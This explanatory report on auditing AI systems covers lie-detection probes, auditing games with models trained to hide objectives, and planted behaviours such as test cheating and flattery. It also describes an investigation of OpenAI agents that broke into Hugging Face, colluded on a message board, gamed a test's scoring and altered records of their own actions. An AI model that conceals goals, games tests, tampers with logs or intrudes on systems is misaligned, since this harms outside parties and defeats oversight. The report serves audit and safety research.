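Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers, so more data made up for most of the missing access, but not all. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A developer who refuses to reveal the whole model could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit of full access by sharing one layer.

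These small differences in AUROC matter when lies are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 replies are lies, as in the 3% example, and an auditor sets the detector to catch 24 of them. If its scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, the detector raises about 160 false alarms at an AUROC of 0.90 and about 20 at 0.98.

The benefit of greater access also depended on the model. The AUROC from the text of the reply alone ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. For Mistral, more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A rule that gave every auditor the same access would therefore provide more than is needed for some models but too little for others.

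The probes did much worse on three kinds of lies they had not seen in training. In the first, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, it contradicted its earlier description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the new kinds. Under the assumptions above, that would raise the number of false alarms to about 570.

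More data often made the probe slightly worse at detecting kinds of lies it was not trained on. The models in the training transcripts had lied because their instructions told them to, so the probe may have learned to recognise traces of such instructions rather than dishonesty in general. Extra access also reduced performance on lies where a model changed its answer, and with 3,000 transcripts the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Rerunning the probe on the kind of lies it was trained on would not have revealed this weakness.

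Some of the published results are also optimistic, because the contour plots show the best of the 64 runs for each combination of resources, chosen by its score on the test data. An auditor who didn't already know the right answers could not tell which run was best.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Goyal and colleagues specified exactly what their probes should detect. Human auditors often don't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published an experiment, which they called an auditing game, that came closer to this situation. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find the objective without telling them what it was.

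*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not.

This result agrees with Casper and colleagues, but only one team worked without the extra access. That team might have failed because it lacked the access, was less skilled or had bad luck. The game also combined white-box access to the weights with outside-the-box access to the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more.

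The researchers also could not settle this by running the game again with the same people, who now knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors vary in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible. Like many audits, the experiment therefore could not be repeated under its original conditions.

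Anthropic replaced the teams with AI agents because agents can begin every attempt without knowing the answer. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its early ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to success.

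These rates may be too high for unfamiliar models, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways people would not, so a tool that helps them may not help human auditors equally.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* tested whether internal access remained useful across many models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

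An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made 10 guesses at the end of each attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and passed on the answers. Two other tools of this type also exceeded 50%. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models given the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

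For one planted behaviour, a black-box tool worked better than tools that examine a model's internals. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The chat-only agent rarely noticed this, and no white-box tool helped. An agent with a black-box tool found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool helped because it led the models to produce imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies.

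*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) reports a similar result for models trained to keep secrets. White-box methods helped an AI auditor, but the best black-box methods helped more.

Neither study proves that internal access has little value. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a white-box tool pointed to the format of programming tests, which was closely related to the planted behaviour of cheating on them, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. They think this problem may shrink as agents become more capable. They also cite another human auditing game, in which models were trained to deliberately underperform on tests and black-box access was not enough.

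The best "black-box" tools also required control over the exact text the model was continuing, which an ordinary chat window and some commercial services do not offer. An outside auditor with a normal customer account might therefore be unable to repeat the 58.0% result on a commercial model. Anyone with suitable computers can rerun the benchmark itself, however, because Sheshadri and colleagues released the models and the agent.

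### Is black-box access enough?

Some audits need more than black-box access, as Casper and colleagues argue, but the experiments do not support a general rule that more access produces better findings. An auditor measuring a difference in outcomes between two groups usually gains more from another thousand queries than from access to the model's internals. Internals, or an independent way of running the model, are necessary when the auditor is trying to catch a developer who substitutes answers.

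When auditors look for hidden behaviours, their skill and tools can matter more than their level of access. Extra access cannot reduce what a perfect auditor could find, since they could ignore anything unhelpful, but real auditors can waste limited time on false leads. In *AuditBench*, one white-box tool meant to make models more honest led them to report faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

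Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose both their access and their methods, and this recommendation has stronger support. In *AuditBench*, the chat-only agent succeeded 35.5% of the time and the best agent 58.0%, although both had black-box access. A reader who knew only the level of access could not tell which kind of audit had been done.

These experiments left parts of the 2024 argument untested. None examined whether auditors who can fine-tune a model find suppressed abilities that others miss, and none gave auditors the developer's documents or internal test results. Anthropic's finding about training data suggests that such outside-the-box access could be valuable, and it should be tested separately from access to the weights.

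### Planted flaws and real ones

Researchers need to know the right answer to score an audit, so they usually plant the flaw themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of the model. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace. The classifiers in Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks had only five inputs each, which made them much simpler than commercial systems.

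Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. The benchmark therefore measures how often an agent finds a flaw, but not how often it would report a flaw in a model that has none, which a real auditor also has to consider.

The success rates give a rough idea of how little a clean result can mean. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw like those in *AuditBench*, and the chat-only agent investigates once without finding it. Even if the auditor can check every guess and discard the wrong ones, the chance that the flaw exists falls only to about 39%. With the best tool, it falls to about 30%.

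Simulated auditors also didn't have to negotiate with a company, wait for its permission, meet its deadlines or let it remove passages from their reports. In *Access Denied*, they received every person's true outcome and racial group, data that many organisations do not collect or will not share. The experiments therefore measure what auditors can find with a given kind of access, but not the obstacles they may face in obtaining that access or publishing their findings.

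Developers could test a particular audit by planting a flaw in a copy of their model and asking the auditors to find it before they examine the real one. Anthropic proposes using auditing games like this to validate audits. If the auditors miss the planted flaw, readers have reason to doubt a clean report on the real model, even if the company never gives a second team access.

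## The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI, August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators examined the incident. Unlike the simulated auditors in those experiments, who were given their data, the investigators had to negotiate for access, and they published an unusually full account of the terms. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the incident, which did not trigger California's mandatory reporting rules.

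### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and took part under a contract with METR. OpenAI invited them and asked both organisations for the analysis, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

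On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their misbehaviour?

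The first six resemble questions from a blog post METR had just published, calling for deeper investigations of serious incidents, ideally by independent researchers, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded three other topics from METR's post: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The team could therefore describe the agents' behaviour but not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

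OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. For the days before that, the team saw one transcript and had OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps. The scope also excluded two things OpenAI had already said publicly, that agents were communicating without permission in May and that they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

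METR's policy is not to take payment for such assessments. OpenAI paid no fee, but it provided free use of its models for the analysis, a contribution the team valued at about $400,000.

The team could describe the scope and terms of the work in general language, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the team changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The team did not see OpenAI's own report before both came out on 26 August, and checking its claims was outside the team's remit.

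### From 285 transcripts to 1,196

The evidence consisted of transcripts and a copy of the message board on which the agents had communicated. The transcripts recorded each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

| | First visit, 29–31 July | Second visit, 5–6 August | Third visit, 15–16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 80, then about 200 more | The same set of about 285 | 1,196, some of which the team already had |
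| How OpenAI chose them | By searching for signs of the break-in | As before | By searching for agents that had used the main message board |
| Message board entries | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| State of the report | No confident conclusions | Fuller, but the team could be missing important events | A near-complete sequence of events |

Searching for signs of the break-in is a sensible way to find relevant transcripts quickly, but the results can't be used to estimate how many agents took part. They over-represent agents that joined the attack and can miss those that refused, or that organised others without accessing Hugging Face themselves. The re-analysts of Study 329 also worked from a selected set of records, but they had made the selection themselves and could tell readers how it was biased. In this investigation, OpenAI, the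 audited party, selected the transcripts, and the team learned how only on its second visit.

On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data. They offered to continue without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble.

To measure the gap in its transcripts, the team took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. It found only three of the 15 authors. Because the sample was so small, this result is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which clearly concerned the attack. It traced 25% of those and estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

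By then, the investigators had submitted a draft that described the missing data. OpenAI invited them back to address the gap and supplied most of what they asked for. They had no power to demand data, but their freedom to report what was missing seems to have given them some leverage. They would have lost that leverage if their contract had let OpenAI delete the passage about the gap.

For the third visit, OpenAI selected every transcript from the test between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address. The report prints this rule in full. With the two sets combined, the team had about 1,300 transcripts and could trace almost any message to its author.

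The additional transcripts filled gaps and corrected mistakes. The investigators had thought one recurring name referred to a phase of a project, but learned that it belonged to an agent. They also discovered that agents had altered the records of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, apparently in small tests.

### How much the final data covered

To estimate what was still missing, the team repeated its tracing test:

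1. It drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out fragments of files.
2. It told an AI agent to search every transcript for the exact action that had written each message, and to try again by other means if the first search failed.
3. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages.
4. For six more it found the probable author but not the action, often because the transcript had lost a stretch of activity or stopped too early.
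5. It found no author for the last one.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the data capture a little over 90% of it. A sample of 100 supports slightly weaker claims. Allowing for chance, 99 matches are consistent with a true share as low as about 94.5%, and 93 matches are consistent with a true share between about 86% and 97%. Neither range changes the main conclusion, since even 86% is a large improvement on 30%.

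The test compares two sets of records from OpenAI, so even with a larger sample it could not detect activity missing from both. The agents sometimes communicated outside the main board, but OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the same internal system. The team thought this estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully. Its own searches suggested that little relevant communication took place outside that system.

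### An OpenAI model did most of the reading

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Two million tokens are roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read. With six days on site, the team gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells to the public.

Sol was poorly suited to reading the transcripts impartially, because copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first may have overstated the problem.

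The analysis agents also made more ordinary errors. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that relying on AI agents could weaken the investigation.

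Wijk and colleagues say that they could not have done similar work in the time available without AI, and they are probably right. The alternative was a much smaller study. They read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves, but Sol had usually selected those parts, so their reading was better at catching false claims than at finding what Sol had overlooked.

### What prevents a repeat

Another team that wanted to repeat the investigation would face several obstacles:

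- OpenAI has withdrawn the main model. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and closed it to research, so the investigators could not put a single question to it.
- The transcripts and messages stayed with OpenAI. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published a letter in which members of Congress asked the company to release the incident logs by 24 August. OpenAI's own report, two days after that deadline, was almost entirely prose with a table of events, according to Forlini.
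- OpenAI capped verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning at thirty. The team's private report had more than 100. It paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases, but readers cannot compare the wording with the original.
- Some of the method is secret. In one chart of technical failures, OpenAI removed the exact counts and the way the team had arrived at them. The team adds that it may have rounded the figures in a manner it does not describe.
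- Nobody has published the exact task. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar points out that both reports describe the prompt and the scoring incentives but neither releases them.
- The team did not repeat some early experiments on the full data. On the first visit it often searched only 10 to 30 transcripts, and it no longer remembers what some of those searches were for. It also added a few anecdotes after leaving the premises, when it could no longer look up the source.

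The last of these had little to do with secrecy. The three investigators were working quickly, and they admit to gaps in their notes that many teams would not mention. But they needed another invitation from OpenAI to go back to a record they had lost track of, whereas a researcher using MIMIC can download the record again.

### Was it independent?

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the investigation. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, as US investigators can after a plane crash.

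The Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal (2026), citing the *New York Times* in a letter to OpenAI, says that the company dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week. The official period was 18 days, but the description fits the evidence the team received. TechSpot reports that Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer questions, including some about the restrictions on the investigators.

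The agreement had excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and that limit soon looked more important. In September, outside researchers found more activity by OpenAI's agents, using public traces they could examine without OpenAI's permission. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a chemistry teacher's wiki between May and July, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. These findings bear directly on the excluded question.

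Some readers argued that the work was not independent, because OpenAI could cut the text and, if it disliked the result, decline to invite anyone next time. The investigators concede part of this. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions.

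They nevertheless stand by their substantive claims and call the exercise an excellent precedent. They say OpenAI was forthcoming, made nine researchers available for detailed conversations, and handed over more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted.

Their admission is a reason to trust some parts of the report more than others. Pressure to keep a company's goodwill would tend to soften criticism, so it casts little doubt on the finding that about 700 agents joined an attack on another company. It is more likely to have affected what the report omits and its praise of OpenAI's cooperation. The statement that OpenAI cut nothing else of importance has the same weakness, because it comes from people who hoped to be invited back. A second reader with access to the uncut draft could settle whether that statement is true in a day or two, without reading any transcripts.

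### What a second team could check from the archive

If OpenAI gave another team the same 1,300 transcripts and the copy of the message board, but no access to a model or to OpenAI's staff, the team could test many but not all of the findings.

| Finding | What the archive allows | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files | A recount, since the report describes how it sorted them and prints many of the search patterns | A check for messages that OpenAI's copy never contained |
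| About 700 agents joined the attack | A new classification with a different model, and human checks on a sample | A count of participants whose transcripts are missing |
| 97 of 100 agents that joined at the peak wanted to learn how the test was scored | A fresh reading of the same 100 transcripts | Questions to the agents, or runs under other conditions |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | A search by a model with no connection to OpenAI | Certainty about deception that left no trace |
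| Impossible tasks helped to cause the misbehaviour | A reading of the reasons the agents gave | An experiment with solvable tasks, or a comparison with agents that never used the board |

The finding about motives is a good one to recheck first, because Sol assigned the motives and the investigators say they had no time to inspect its classifications in detail. The finding on deception also deserves a recheck, because it is a negative result from a reader that tended to excuse the agents it was judging.

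A second team would need another model for both jobs, which raises the problem PhysioNet faces with hospital notes. Sending the transcripts to a rival such as Anthropic would reveal OpenAI's secrets to that rival. The team could instead run an openly downloadable model on OpenAI's computers, but that model would be worse at reading the transcripts.

The archive would help least with the question that OpenAI added, whether agents with impossible tasks were more likely to misbehave. The creators of the test estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues give a plausible explanation of how such tasks pushed agents towards cheating, and OpenAI's report supports it. According to Forlini, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board belonged to the hardest 22%. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the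 transcripts cover only those that found the board. To answer the question, a second team would also need transcripts from agents that never joined in. OpenAI could add a random sample of those without restoring the withdrawn model.

OpenAI is the only source for some statements, including its assurance about the days before 7 July and its claim that it never intended to release the main model publicly. Events on Hugging Face's side are easier to confirm because the company published its own account, with code and evidence from its systems, on 29 July, before the investigators began. Both companies say the attack ended on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

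## METR's assessments at Anthropic and other developers

OpenAI called METR in after a single incident and gave it six days. METR has worked with Anthropic repeatedly since 2025, usually to review the company's own reports on its models' risks. Over that period, METR gained access to far more evidence and more control over its publications. But when METR published its most detailed assessment in November 2026, it could not show readers most of the evidence that had persuaded it.

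### An outsider judges the redactions

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team both the complete draft and the version it planned to publish, along with other internal material, including a critique by one of its teams.

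METR agreed that the risk was very low. At Anthropic's request, it also judged the redactions by four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
- Balance: whether the redactions weighed the company's interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether the removed passages mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

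The redactions were small and covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filters its training data. METR thought them reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence on how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate, but it did not publish the number, and METR could not verify it directly.

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its conclusions depended on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It was able to interview only one and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR's written questions had more effect. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company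 investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of METR's points. Readers do not know which issues were dropped.

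In 2026 METR began publishing more than one version of its reviews. METR (2026) issued separate reviews of the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how they differed. It did the same for a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether AI could automate research, and directed readers to its original review to see what it had thought before Anthropic made corrections.

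In that original review, METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk, and that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The February report had no marked redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discloses that METR did not examine whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A report that omits such evidence can be harder to check than one with several redactions, even if nothing in it is redacted.

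### Four developers and a silent exit

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside those companies could start operating without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, each company provided its most capable internal model, the model's unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the company used AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

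The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. This improved on earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit certain reports for approval.

However, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. If five developers had joined and the one with the worst results had left, readers would have seen four names and had no way to know about the fifth. METR acknowledges that it offered this option to keep good relationships with companies and did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

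METR also disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it calls subjective. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without readers being told. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The omissions probably matter little to the report's general conclusion about the industry, but they make the report a poor guide to which of the four developers is safest.

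### METR's October 2026 policy

METR set out its current approach in October 2026. The developer may still redact non-public information, but METR has the right to disclose whether the developer did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR discloses this in a redaction summary at the top of the report. The summary resembles the qualified opinion that a financial auditor gives when something prevented a complete check, in that readers still get a conclusion along with a warning.

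The policy did not cover every later review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, explains that the METR reviewers had begun under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. They worked only from the company's internal risk report.

| Assessment | What METR saw | What developers could do | What they did |
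|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | The full risk report, other internal documents and one employee | Review the text before publication | Changed nothing |
| May 2026 pilot | Internal models and confidential information from four developers | Redact non-public information or leave silently | Removed some supporting details |
| Review of 20 October 2026 | The internal version of one risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | Redacted nothing |
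| Assessment of 5 November 2026 | Internal research data and about 15 employees | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed a great deal from the November assessment, even though it had less power over it than over the 20 October review, where it had the most power and did not use it. This is most likely because the November work examined how Anthropic builds better models, which would interest its competitors. Readers therefore need the redaction summary as well as the contract to judge how complete a report is.

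### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its November assessment, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. This matters for safety because outsiders could have less and less time to test each new model if a developer's models help build their successors.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the Anthropic assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks. The three investigators at OpenAI had less than four person-weeks on site in total.

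METR held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information. METR therefore had outside-the-box access, meaning that it studied Anthropic's measurements of its newest models instead of making its own.

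METR took no payment from Anthropic, just as it took none from OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR is funded by donations, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Near the end of the period, six METR employees became embedded evaluators at Anthropic. The company gave them equipment and a place to work but kept the authority to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to see material too sensitive to publish and to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

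### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. In its standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

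Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Finding the values that best fit all the known results gives every model a capability score, even if no two models were run on exactly the same benchmarks.

METR then compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It estimated an acceleration of 1.9, meaning that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it.

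| Calculation | Growth since October 2025 compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval stays well above 1, the value that would mean no acceleration. But Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. The wider range came from different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, and METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration.

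METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. First, Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress. In the example above, if the true earlier rate was 13.5 points a year instead of 10, the same recent growth would be an acceleration of only 1.4. Second, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them less informative.

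Most of the METR team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The models could be improving more slowly at open-ended research, and the benchmarks would not show it.

### What Anthropic removed

According to the redaction summary in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked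 it to hide.

METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to the summary, this table and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. A reader who disagrees with METR can therefore see which conclusions might depend on undisclosed evidence.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers can't tell whether METR ruled out a shortage of computing power with strong evidence or simply found no evidence of one.

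Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason deserves more weight than the first, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the risk that METR was studying. METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, whereas in 2025 it had told readers that it considered the redactions justified.

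### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Even with these redactions, the assessment revealed information no outsider could have found. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors.

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

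Taken literally, the public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader would probably have understood it to mean that the acceleration was comfortably below two, when it was close to two and Anthropic was unsure which side it was on. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

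The "factor of 2" in August and METR's 1.9 measure different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared recent growth in test scores with earlier growth. AI could double the speed of research while scores rose no faster than before, for instance if the remaining problems had become harder.

### What an outsider can recompute

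Anyone can test released models and look for acceleration in public scores. Epoch AI has done so using four ways of choosing which models to include. One includes only models that beat every earlier release, and another includes only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A critic who prefers a different selection can rerun the analysis with it.

Public data give a less clear answer than METR's. Mowshowitz, who believes the acceleration is real, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and no other change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule out this reading. These models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

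An outsider cannot reproduce the 1.9 figure from public scores alone. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR's chart shows points for the unreleased models, so a reader could estimate their values and refit the lines. This would catch a mistake in the fitting but not a wrong score.

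| Finding | What an outsider can do | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Released models are improving faster | Test them, or reanalyse public scores | Little |
| Anthropic's scores are growing 1.9 times as fast | Refit the lines from the chart | Scores on internal benchmarks and for unreleased models |
| Growth is 1.4 times as fast across all developers | Repeat a similar analysis with public scores | The exact scores METR used |
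| One of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97 in August | Nothing | The private figures and METR's calculation |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Build a model with assumed inputs | Interviews and internal data |
| No obvious bottleneck lies ahead | Argue from general trends | The redacted analysis |

The 80% figure is an outside estimate based on assumed inputs, and METR called it a guess. METR confidently ruled out only one rival explanation, faster growth in the computing power used to train models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises another, the computing power that researchers use for experiments. It borrows a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI doubled the effective amount of labour and nothing else changed, progress would be 1.46 times as fast. If Anthropic also doubled its experimental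 computing power, progress would be twice as fast, and labour alone would account for less than half of the increase.

Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. But he infers the growth in experimental computing power from Anthropic's incentives, reasoning that faster researchers need more of it. Someone with the company's figures could test that assumption.

A single published number can make such arguments much easier. Anthropic disclosed that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used this figure to calculate that, if each line was as useful as before, AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some colleagues disagreed, and Kwa noted that an AI model had checked the mathematics but no second person had. Readers who doubt the assumption about code quality can change it and recalculate.

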